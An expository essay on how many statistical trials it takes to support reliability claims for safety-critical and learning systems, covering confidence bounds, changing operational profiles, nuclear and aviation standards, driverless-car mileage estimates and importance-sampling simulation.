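# How many trials it takes to show that a learning system is safe in a changing environment

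## What a reliability claim says and how learning changes it

Statistical testing measures a system's reliability by running it many times under realistic conditions and counting the failures. Nuclear engineers apply it to the computers that shut down reactors. Makers of driverless cars use the same reasoning when they cite the miles their cars have driven without a fatal crash. The method assumes that the system in service is the same one that was tested and that it works in the same conditions. That assumption fails if the software learns from experience. It also fails if the conditions change, even if the software never learns.

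A typical claim reads: at most one failure in 10,000 trials, with 95% confidence. Each part of it needs explaining.

### Trials, failures and the failure probability

A trial is one unit of use that ends in success or failure. The unit is obvious for a reactor protection system, which acts only when temperature or pressure leaves the safe range. Each such event, which engineers call a demand, is one trial. A telephone exchange runs all day without a natural break, but Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, showed how to divide continuous operation into discrete runs, each of which turns a set of inputs into a set of outputs. For a driverless car, the usual unit is a mile. The choice of unit matters because one failure in 10,000 miles and one failure in 10,000 journeys are very different levels of safety.

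Musa and Ackerman define a failure as any departure from the requirements, including a correct response that comes too late. Safety assessors usually narrow this to one failure of interest, such as a fatal crash or a reactor that does not shut down. The failure probability, p, is the chance that a trial ends in that failure.

It may seem odd to speak of chance here. A program that never changes will typically give the same answer to the same input every time. The chance comes from the inputs, because nobody knows which situation the program will meet next and it handles some situations wrongly. So p depends on the program and on its use together. Engineers call the description of that use, how often each kind of situation occurs in real operation, the operational profile. If situation i makes up a share wᵢ of real use, and the program fails in that situation with probability pᵢ, then

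p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

If the shares change, p can change too, without anyone touching a line of code.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a small example of how much this can matter. A program that tells cats from dogs recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 900 dogs and 100 cats and reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a German customer who photographs the two at random can expect 90.7% accuracy. Both testers calculated correctly, but they sampled cats and dogs in proportions that don't match the customer's profile.

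### Two kinds of confidence

The phrase "with 95% confidence" causes more trouble than the rest of the claim, because it has two meanings.

Suppose a system passes every trial. If its chance p of failing a trial were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of n successes in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 trials. After 30,000 successes, an assessor can therefore say that either p is below one in 10,000 or the test produced a result that had at most a 5% chance of occurring. One in 10,000 is then a confidence bound, an upper limit on p set by a procedure that is wrong at most a stated share of the time.

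The 5% is the error rate of the procedure, not the chance that this particular system is worse than the limit. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* lists the corresponding error about confidence intervals among the most common misinterpretations. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* adds that the 95% holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct, which matters a good deal for learning systems.

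To state the chance that p lies at or below the limit, an assessor also needs a belief about p from before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) compares the two approaches. In the Bayesian approach, the assessor starts with a prior, which spreads probability over the possible values of p. The probability of each value is then raised or lowered according to how likely that value made the observed results. Adding up the updated probabilities of all values at or below the limit gives the posterior confidence, which is the probability that p lies in that range, given the prior and the test results.

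A toy case shows how much posterior confidence can vary under the same confidence bound. Suppose an assessor believes that a system is either good, with p equal to one in 100,000, or bad, with p equal to 20 in 100,000. A good system has a 74% chance of passing 30,000 trials in a row, and a bad one has a chance of about 0.25%. After 30,000 successes, an assessor who began with even odds is 99.7% confident that the system is good, while one who began with only a 1% belief that it was good is 75% confident. Both can quote the same 95% confidence bound.

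Zhao and colleagues ask how many miles without a fatality would support, at 95% confidence, the claim that a driverless car is as safe as American drivers were in 2013, when there were about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. The classical confidence bound requires 275 million miles. Bayesian posterior confidence requires 69 million if the assessor is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10% sure. Both Bayesian figures use the most pessimistic prior that fits the stated belief. A reader therefore needs to know whether a reported "95% confidence" is classical or Bayesian and, if it is Bayesian, what justified the prior.

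### What the calculation takes for granted

The figure of 30,000 assumes that the failure probability is the same on every trial, that the trials are independent (the result of one does not affect the chances of failure in another), that testers draw the trials from the operational profile, and that every failure is detected.

All of this applies outside AI too. According to *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016), the international safety standard IEC 61508 requires a matching profile, independent runs and an adequate means of detecting failures. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) gives much the same conditions for the devices that EDF Energy tests for British nuclear stations.

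Failures are easy to detect when the right answer is obvious. For example, every simulated reactor incident should end in a shutdown, so a missing shutdown is a failure. Kuball's group had to build a check for a new valve controller, and did so by comparing the controller's behaviour with that of a model controller and of the obsolete device it was to replace. If a check catches only half of all failures, regardless of their kind, a clean record limits only the rate of failures it can catch, so the upper limit on p is twice what it would be with a perfect check.

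Independence is harder to judge. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, accept that it is a reasonable assumption when demands are rare and the system and its surroundings effectively reset between them. But failures can cluster, because real inputs often come in sequences, and a sequence that enters a region the software handles badly may stay there for a while. Salako and Zhao model this with a second number, the probability that one failure follows another. In the extreme case, where a failure always leads to another failure and a success to another success, the chance of n successes in a row is 1 − p for any n, so thirty thousand successful trials provide no more evidence of reliability than one.

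Real systems are rarely that bad, but Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point to results in which small departures from independence significantly affect the conclusion. Programs that keep information between runs are an obvious concern, because the outcome of each run may depend on earlier ones. *MCPA* (2019), a paper on program analysis, suggests treating the runs of such a program as steps in one long execution.

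*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997) defines statistical testing by its use of sampling from the operational profile, in which a random process generates test cases with the probabilities they would have in actual use. Someone must know those probabilities beforehand, and they must not change.

### How the system and its surroundings change

A version is the system between two changes to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts in a neural network), code, tools or stored memory. By this definition, an AI agent that saves a note for later use becomes a new version, even if nobody has retrained it. Non-stationarity is change over time in the system, its operational profile or both, so that p also changes. It takes several forms, which introduce errors into different parts of the calculation.

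**A frozen system in a stable setting.** A washing machine's controller runs the same program on similar loads for its whole life. Musa and Ackerman's 1989 example was software permanently installed in a computer terminal. All four assumptions can hold for such systems, and the nuclear industry works to make them hold. Engineers tested the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, on 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands. Such a system normally resets after each shutdown, so the software starts each demand in the same state.

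Some systems are updated in steps, as when a car downloads new driving software overnight. The update breaks the assumption of one constant p, although p may be constant before it and constant again after it. The strict response is to restart the count of trials from zero. Bishop and Povyakalo describe this as the rule for nuclear protection software, where engineers who find a failure in testing correct the software and retest it from scratch. Kuball reports an example in which a device meant to raise an alarm when strain changed too quickly missed some changes just beyond the alarm threshold, because an undocumented feature rounded one of its time settings down to the nearest five seconds. The engineers changed the settings and ran a new set of tests, with no failures.

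Restarting the trials after every update is practical when a test lasts a minute, but much less so when the trials are hundreds of millions of miles. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask how far the miles driven by a Version-A can count towards a Version-B that is probably no worse. This is only probable because an update that fixes one kind of failure can introduce another.

Some systems learn continuously, such as a spam filter that adjusts itself each time its user marks a message as junk. This breaks the assumption of a constant p. It also breaks independence, because a mistake on one message changes how the filter treats the next. Under a strict reading of the definition of a version, such a system has at most one trial per version, so the current version has no record, however long the system has been running.

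The US Food and Drug Administration's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper on medical devices, distinguishes "locked" algorithms, which give the same result each time they receive the same input, from adaptive ones, which change their behaviour through a defined learning process. The framework treats these as the ends of a spectrum and splits adaptation into two stages. In the learning stage, the algorithm works out a change, for instance from new cases in its training data. In the update stage, the changed algorithm goes into use. For a reliability claim, only the update starts a new version, so continual learning (learning after deployment) can happen in steps or without pause, depending on how often its results reach users. When the agency later issued final guidance on changes that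 a manufacturer can agree with it in advance, the trade news site Healthcare Dive reported that all the AI devices then on the market were still locked.

Zhao and colleagues argue for keeping p constant even here. A driverless car may have a simple safety subsystem that does not learn and that stops the car when the rest of the system fails. If the subsystem catches nearly every failure, the overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while the learning part changes. They are right to offer this only as a first approximation, because learning also changes which failures the subsystem has to catch.

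**A frozen system whose surroundings change.** A driver-assistance camera tested in summer is used in snow for the first time. The system has not changed, but its trials no longer come from the operational profile, and p changes with the profile. Bishop and Povyakalo work through a case of this kind. A protection system passes 3,000 simulated demands of five kinds, which gives a 95% confidence bound of about one failure in 1,000. The rarest kind received only six of those tests, because the planners expected it to make up 0.2% of real demands. If it makes up 10.2% instead, the bound rises to about 40 in 1,000, even though the software and test results are the same. Six successes are weak evidence, which mattered little while such demands were rare. At the 5% level, they are compatible with a system that fails on 39% of such demands, and 39% of 10.2% is 4%.

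**A system that alters its own surroundings.** A traffic app that predicts a clear side street can send thousands of drivers into it and fill it up. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome being predicted. This again invalidates the operational profile, but better sampling before release cannot fix the problem. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) notes, using travel times as an example, that one can hardly anticipate the distribution a forecasting system will produce without deploying it first.

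Outside change usually goes on at the same time. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two in one model, which for an operational profile reads

profile at time t = (1 − a) × D(v) + a × Pₜ

Here D(v) is the mix of situations that version v brings about, Pₜ is the mix that the outside world supplies at time t, and a is the outside world's share, which may vary. Lee and Zrnic study average prediction loss, which equals p if a failure counts as a loss of one and a success as zero. If the version is frozen and a is zero, the profile settles as soon as the system goes into use and p stays constant from then on, though it may differ from the p in the tests. If the system learns, every update can change both how it handles each situation and which situations it meets.

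Exponent (2018), an engineering consultancy, asked makers of driverless cars when the original test results stop applying to a car that keeps learning for its whole life. For most learning systems there will be no clear moment, because old trials become less relevant gradually, at a rate that nobody observes directly. The assessor has to decide how much to conclude about the version in use now from trials of earlier versions, often in conditions that have since changed.

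## How many trials a fixed system needs

Suppose the system and its operational profile stay fixed, the trials are independent, and the testers catch every failure. The number of trials needed then depends on the limit the assessor wants to claim, the required confidence, and how many failures the test plan allows. Even in this easy case, the assessor often needs more trials than anyone can run.

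### Tests that allow no failures

If p is the limit the assessor wants to claim, a system exactly at the limit passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and a worse system does so less often. For 95% confidence, the assessor chooses n so that

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides, and remembering that ln(1 − p) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The numerator is −2.996, and when p is small, the denominator is very nearly −p. So n is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. Conversely, after n trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is about 3/n.

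| Claimed limit p | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence | Failure-free trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² (one in 100) | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million |
| 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

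Raising the confidence level takes fewer extra trials than setting a stricter limit. Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes about 50% more trials, and going from 95% to 99.9% takes a little over twice as many. Dividing the limit by ten always multiplies the number of trials by ten.

Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. If none of 3,000 patients had a seizure, the upper limit on the risk of a seizure is one in 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that a side effect nobody has seen can end up with a higher official frequency than its true one. This happens because 3/n is an upper limit, not an estimate. The natural estimate, failures divided by trials, is zero when there have been no failures, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini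 (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, consider that likely to be too optimistic.

The confidence level needed depends on how the result will be used. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wants a high level, such as 99%, when tests help to justify a safety system. For a failure limit of one in 10,000, ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) says this takes about 46,000 tests without failure. When engineers only need a best estimate for a model of the whole plant, ONR accepts 50% confidence, which takes about 7,000 tests. At 50% confidence, a system slightly worse than the limit still has almost an even chance of passing.

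### Tests that allow some failures

A single failure need not sink the claim, provided the test is longer. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report on driverless cars, give the general formula. If the plan allows up to k failures, n must be large enough that a system exactly at the limit would have k or fewer failures at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≤ 0.05

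The first term is the chance of no failures, the next is the chance of exactly one, and so on up to k. For small p, the sum depends almost entirely on np, the average number of failures that a system at the limit would have. The sum falls to 5% at np = 4.7 if the plan allows one failure and at np = 6.3 if it allows two. Supporting a claimed failure rate of at most one in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 trials if the plan allows no failures, 47,000 if it allows one, and 63,000 if it allows two.

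The tester has to choose k before the test begins. Suppose a tester plans a failure-free test, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4.7/p trials in total, hoping to see no more. A system exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. If the tester is also willing to extend the test after a second failure, the probability rises to 9.4%. A final report that claimed 95% confidence would therefore be wrong.

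Allowing failures makes sense for a car whose maker accepts occasional crashes, but it is of little use for nuclear protection software, where any failure restarts the count of trials.

### Good systems that fail the test

The 5% in these calculations limits the consumer's risk, which is the chance of approving a system that is worse than claimed. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a system that is good enough. A test's power is the chance that a good enough system passes, and the failure-free test has very low power.

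Take a system that fails half as often as the limit allows. Over 3/p trials it will have 1.5 failures on average, and its chance of having none is e⁻¹·⁵, or about 22%. It is twice as good as required, yet the test rejects it more than three times out of four. Even a system ten times as good as required passes only 74% of the time. The chances improve if the plan allows failures and runs for longer:

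| Failures allowed | Trials for 95% confidence | Chance of passing if twice as good as required | Chance of passing if ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7/p | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3/p | 39% | 97% |
| 12 | 19.4/p | 82% | over 99.9% |

If a system's failure rate is half the allowed limit, the tester needs more than six times as many trials as the rule of three suggests to give it a four-in-five chance of passing. For a limit of one failure in 10,000 trials, that is 194,000 trials rather than 30,000. A developer who can run only 30,000 trials needs a system with a failure rate about one-thirteenth of the limit to have the same chance of passing.

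Failing a short test is therefore weak evidence against a system. A system exactly at the limit fails the test 95% of the time, and one with half that failure rate still fails it 78% of the time, so a failure does little to distinguish them. The rule of three gives the fewest trials that could support a claim, which is too few for a test that a decent system is likely to pass.

### One failure in a billion

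Aviation has had to meet requirements like those in the bottom rows of the first table for decades. American and European rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of an aircraft type. Bishop and colleagues explain that engineers translate this into a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out at NASA what it would take to test software to a similar standard. They considered a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. If the chance of failure is the same at every moment, the average time to failure is

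10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

Running many copies at once divides the wait:

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli add that cost rarely allows more than ten copies of such systems.

Even the 114 years are too few, because one failure is weak evidence about the rate. Butler and Finelli calculate that a test which stops at the first failure, with a 5% producer's risk, would accept a system ten times worse than required more than half the time. Reducing that chance to about 1% means continuing to the third failure, which takes 342 years on average with 10,000 copies. A tester could stop after 93 years if the copies had run for about 8.2 billion hours between them with fewer than three failures, because the system would already have passed. But this test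 is only designed to catch systems ten times worse than required. To limit the risk of accepting anything worse than required, the system must complete three billion missions without a failure, by the rule of three, which again takes 10,000 copies 342 years.

Safety is easier to demonstrate for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. A flight control system that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 360,000 inputs in ten hours, so the allowed probability of failure per input is only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. A system that handles one input a day has far fewer chances to fail. If testing each input took a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula would give an expected wait of 1.3 years for the first failure, with a single copy under test. They are right not to make much of this, because systems that act rarely usually take longer to process each input, and checking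 the answer often takes longer than producing it.

They are no more hopeful about reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failure rates seen as engineers remove bugs.

An assessor might be able to build a very strict claim out of weaker ones. Suppose two protection systems each fail on one demand in 10,000. If they fail independently, both fail on the same demand once in 100 million. Testing each system 46,000 times without a failure would support the one-in-100-million claim with at least 98% confidence, while testing the pair directly would take about 390 million trials.

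All of this depends on failures being independent, and Butler and Finelli show how hard that is to check. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But if some inputs are difficult for all three, joint failures could happen as often as once in 100,000 hours. Even then, a year of testing would most likely show none. A tester who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of more than 300. The only sure way to check for independence is to count joint failures directly, which takes as many trials as testing the whole system.

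There is also evidence that programs share weaknesses. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. ONR still treats the independence of two complex computer systems as an open question. Sizewell B needed an overall limit of 10⁻⁷, typically made up of 10⁻³ for the primary protection system and 10⁻⁴ for the secondary one. The justification for this limit relied on the secondary system being simple hardware.

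Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini called such requirements "ultra-high" in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993. In the definition that Bishop and colleagues use, a requirement is ultra-high if a system could fall short of it and still pass any test that its makers could practically run. The boundary is therefore not a fixed number. Testing for a failure rate of one in a million is practical if a trial takes a second on a computer, but not if each trial is a reactor emergency that takes an hour to simulate on a single test rig.

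Littlewood and Strigini also put the problem in Bayesian terms. Suppose an assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats all rates as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is

t / (t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. It must run for about 10¹⁰ hours without failing before the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight falls to 10⁻⁹. This is the same as Butler and Finelli's average time to failure. An assessor who has good reason to expect a low failure rate needs less testing, but part of the confidence then comes from that reason rather than from the trials.

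### Driverless cars against human drivers

Zhao and colleagues took their classical bound of 275 million miles from Kalra and Paddock, who applied the failure-free formula to the 2013 rate of 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That figure has the weakness of every failure-free test. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a fatality, and a car 20% safer would have a 9% chance. Kalra and Paddock call the figure a lower bound, and they go on to ask how far cars would have to drive if they sometimes fail. The table gives the miles needed for 95% confidence, and the time the same 100 cars would take to drive them:

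| Event counted | To show a rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures in the test | To measure the car's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | To show a lower rate than human drivers', if the car is 20% better (80% power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatalities | 275 million; 12.5 years | 8.8 billion; 400 years | 11 billion; 500 years |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million; 2 months | 125 million; 5.7 years | 161 million; 7.3 years |
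| Reported crashes | 1.6 million; 1 month | 51 million; 2.3 years | 65 million; 3 years |

A 20% improvement would save thousands of lives a year in the United States, so it is well worth detecting. If H is the human fatality rate per mile and the car improves on it by a fraction A, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the miles needed can be written as

n = 6.2 × (1 − A) / (A² × H)

The 6.2 comes from requiring 95% confidence and 80% power. With 50% power, it drops to 2.7, and the distance needed to show a 20% improvement drops from 11 billion miles to 5 billion, which would take the fleet about 225 years to drive. But a car that really is 20% better would then have only a 50% chance of passing the test.

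Because of the A² term, halving the improvement roughly quadruples the miles needed to prove it. Proving a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the 100 cars. The distances are so large because chance variation hides small differences. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the better car about 99, and the test has to show that this gap is not due to chance.

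The formula is inaccurate for much safer cars. It uses the bell-shaped normal curve to approximate the number of failures, which Kalra and Paddock say is reasonable when the expected number is above 30. At 80% power, the expected number is that high only for improvements of up to about 30%. For a car that halves the fatality rate, the formula gives 1.1 billion miles, while an exact calculation gives about 1.8 billion. For a car that cuts the rate by 90%, the formula gives 70 million miles, which is too low, because even a test with no fatalities has to cover 275 million miles. A test that allows one fatality in 435 million miles would give such a car a 92% chance of passing.

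Kalra and Paddock also treat the human rate as a known constant, though they explain why it isn't. One year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate. The rate also changes over time, and was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. Injuries and crashes are underreported, by 25% and 60% respectively in one study they cite. Allowing for all this would take even more miles. A weaker claim, such as that the car is at most slightly worse than a human driver, would take fewer miles to show when its makers expect the car to be better.

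The estimates in years assume a fleet of 100 cars, which was larger than any in 2016 but smaller than commercial fleets since. With 10,000 cars driving around the clock, 275 million miles would take less than seven weeks and 11 billion about five years. Fatality rates can therefore be compared, but only once thousands of cars are on the road. Before that, the practical comparisons are of injuries and crashes. These are useful, but they don't establish how fatality rates compare, because a car could have fewer minor crashes than human drivers and still have more of the rare severe ones.

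### Evidence from outside the trials

Butler and Finelli saw only two solutions, both unattractive. Engineers could relax the requirement to a level that tests can reach, or give up on measuring reliability by experiment. An obvious reply is that assessors can look beyond tests to how a system was designed, who checked it and what they found.

Bishop and colleagues report that Western civil aviation regulators ask for no statistical or probabilistic argument about design faults, including software faults. For these faults, a manufacturer only has to show that it followed good development practice, as set out in guidelines such as DO-178C, to get certification. The rules still include the 10⁻⁹ requirement, but nobody demonstrates that the software meets it.

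UK nuclear regulation requires both kinds of evidence, an approach that Bishop and colleagues call more realistic. The developer must demonstrate sound design practice, quality management and a test of every function, which ONR calls "production excellence". People independent of the supplier must then examine the finished system, and ONR highly recommends statistical testing as part of the case. However good the evidence, ONR currently considers one in 10,000 the lowest failure probability that can be justified for any single computer-based safety system. Tens of thousands of trials are enough to check that level, and the plant meets stricter targets by adding other layers of protection.

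Even with the cap, applicants and regulators can disagree about how many tests are needed. When the energy company EDF and the reactor builder AREVA sought approval for a new reactor design, they offered 5,000 statistical tests of its protection system, with a possible 50,000 on a simulator as a research activity. ONR's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* records that the regulator still expected 50,000 tests. As the table of failure-free trials shows, 5,000 clean tests support a limit of only about nine failures in 10,000 at 99% confidence, which is nine times the claimed rate.

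By November 2012 the companies had agreed, and EDF and AREVA's *I&C tools, development process and substantiation* (2012) proposes 50,000 tests on the final release of the software. It also includes an independent analysis comparing the code with its specification and a check on the tools that translate the code into machine instructions. EDF's 2017 plan for Hinkley Point C repeats the figure, according to the University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*.

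Here too, a good system could fail. A system with a failure probability of one in 100,000, a tenth of the claimed figure, has about a 39% chance of failing at least once in 50,000 tests. But the failure would at least give the engineers a fault to correct. Researchers at Bristol ran statistical tests on a turret control system that had already been through standard testing. They found every fault the standard methods had found, and some new ones.

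So evidence about development can justify more trust than the trials alone would support, but it doesn't quantify that trust. No one can say how much following DO-178C lowers p, so outsiders cannot check whether it closes the gap between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁹. Aviation's approach is easier to accept because regulators also require airlines to report serious incidents, and accident rates have fallen for decades.

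The reply is even weaker for driverless cars. Bishop and colleagues point out that these cars use machine learning for key functions, which undermines the mature methods for checking ordinary software against its requirements. An engineer can compare a reactor's shutdown code with its specification line by line, but can't do this for a neural network that learned to recognise pedestrians from examples, so the case for the network's safety must rely more on trials.

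## What a trial costs and what simulation saves

The trial counts so far cover one version in one environment. The cost of keeping a claim up to date depends on four numbers:

total cost = V × E × n × c

V is the number of versions that need their own claim, E is the number of environments in which the claim must hold separately, n is the number of trials per claim, and c is the cost of running one trial and judging its result. A fixed mix of environments counts as one environment, because testers can draw trials from the whole mix.

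Simon Burton, a safety director at the engineering company Bosch, gives a value of n for driverless cars in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020). German crash statistics suggest a target of one collision per 3.85 million km. To support that claim with 95% confidence, a car must drive 11.6 million km without a collision. Burton adds that testers would have to start again every time they changed the car's function or its environment. The table shows how many cars this would take if they drove day and night at 40 km/h:

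| Versions a year | Regions | Test distance a year | Cars needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11.6 million km | 33 |
| 12 | 1 | 139 million km | 400 |
| 12 | 4 | 557 million km | 1,600 |
| 365 | 4 | 17 billion km | 48,000 |

The claim is the same in every row, so n never changes. Learning raises V, and selling the car in more places raises E. If the car learns after every trial, no fleet is large enough. Testers can freeze a copy and test that, but the claim then covers only the copy. Butler and Finelli similarly note in a footnote that if p changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest.

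Developers and their markets determine V and E, so testers can save only on n and c.

### Running and judging a trial

Butler and Finelli's formula for the expected time to the first failure is R/p, where R is the time it takes to test one input and p is the probability of failure per input. A failure-free test at 95% confidence takes three times as long. If the limit on p is one in 10,000, the test needs 30,000 inputs, which take three weeks on a single test rig at one minute each. But R includes the time needed to judge each result. If an expert needs ten minutes per result, the judging alone takes 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

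Some trial results are hard to judge whatever the budget. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes, for instance by braking. If the monitor allows the manoeuvre and nothing else interferes, later events show whether it was right. If it brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Assessors then have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, including how other drivers would have reacted, and the answer depends on their model. Simpler records are cheaper to keep, but the paper shows that a log which counts failures without separating missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use it cautiously.

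Simulation reduces c, the cost of each trial, because computers can run many trials at once, often faster than real time, and the simulator records every collision exactly. Simulation alone doesn't reduce n, the number of trials needed. To reduce n, testers have to choose which situations to simulate.

### Drawing dangerous situations more often

Most trials provide little information because almost any car can handle an empty, straight road. Importance sampling draws dangerous situations more often than they occur in real use, then corrects the results for this oversampling.

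Suppose that in 1 of 10,000 trials a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and that the car never fails in any other situation. Testers stage this 300 times, and the car stops every time. By the rule of three, it fails in at most 1% of such situations, with 95% confidence. Their contribution to p is therefore at most

0.0001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶

Ordinary sampling would need about 3 million failure-free trials to support the same limit. Only about 300 of those trials would include the pedestrian, and the rest would add no evidence for it.

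To estimate p as a whole, testers draw from all situations, but in different proportions from real use. They give each trial a weight, which is the probability of its situation in real use divided by its probability in the test. They then add up the weights of the failed trials and divide by the total number of trials. Say that half of 2,000 trials include the pedestrian. Each of these has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and each of the others has a weight of about 2. If the car hits the pedestrian ten times and never fails otherwise, the estimate of p is

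10 × 0.0002 / 2,000 = 10⁻⁶

The 300-trial test needs fewer trials because testers assume that everything outside the chosen situation is safe. In the mixed test, one failure in an ordinary trial would add 2/2,000 to the estimate and make it a thousand times larger. But 1,000 ordinary trials will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000. To show directly that ordinary driving contributes no more than 10⁻⁶, testers would need the 3 million trials they were trying to avoid. The assumption therefore needs other support, such as a long record of ordinary driving or a good understanding of how the car works.

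Testers also need to know how often the danger arises. If it arises in 1 in 10,000 trials, measuring that rate to within 20% takes about 100 occurrences, or about a million observed trials. Recordings of human drivers can supply these trials cheaply if a driverless car would meet the danger about as often as human drivers do.

When these conditions hold, the advantage of importance sampling grows with the precision required. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) compares it with ordinary sampling on a simple simulation of one car braking behind another. The error bound from ordinary sampling shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trials, while the bound from importance sampling shrank almost in inverse proportion to the number itself. At those rates, reducing the bound to a tenth takes about 100 times as many trials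 with ordinary sampling and about ten times as many with importance sampling.

### Accelerated driving tests

In real traffic, nobody can list all the dangerous situations in advance, so testers have to search for them. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) searched for them on a simulated 2 km stretch of motorway in California. The tested car shared the road with five others, driven by neural networks that imitated recorded human drivers. A trial counted as dangerous if the time left before a collision fell below a threshold. The researchers ran a batch of simulations, picked out the most dangerous 1%, made situations like those more likely, and repeated the process. This led to traffic that boxed the car in, with the vehicles behind it going 20% faster.

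This traffic produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. For the simpler of two driving programs, it reduced the variance of the estimate (a measure of how much the estimate would differ between repeated tests) by a factor of 2 to 16, so 100,000 weighted simulations gave as precise an estimate as 200,000 to 1.6 million plain ones. However, the search had already used 500,000 simulations. Counting those, importance sampling saved simulations only where the variance fell more than sixfold, which it did only for the rarer events.

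Feng, Sun and colleagues achieved far larger savings by training the surrounding traffic (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). Most of the simulated cars behaved like recorded human drivers, but a neural network chose when one of them might cut in or brake, and with what probability. The network learned by trial and error and was rewarded for lowering the variance. Ordinary training fails here because uneventful moments make up over 99% of the driving data, so the researchers discarded them.

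On 400 metres of simulated two-lane motorway, the tested car crashed about 1.6 times in 10 million ordinary tests and about 3 times in 1,000 accelerated tests, which used trained traffic. Measuring the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million ordinary tests or 91,000 accelerated ones, 2,100 times fewer. The saving was smaller than the 20,000-fold increase in crash frequency because the crashes in accelerated tests had unequal weights, which made each one less informative. Accelerated testing needed about 290 crashes to reach the precision that ordinary testing reaches with about 30.

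Feng and colleagues then drove a real car on two test tracks, with virtual traffic around it. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on a motorway track and 117 on an urban one, and calculated that ordinary testing would have taken more than 20 million tests on each. These counts leave out the training of the virtual traffic. The tests varied only the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, so they provide no evidence about rain or fog.

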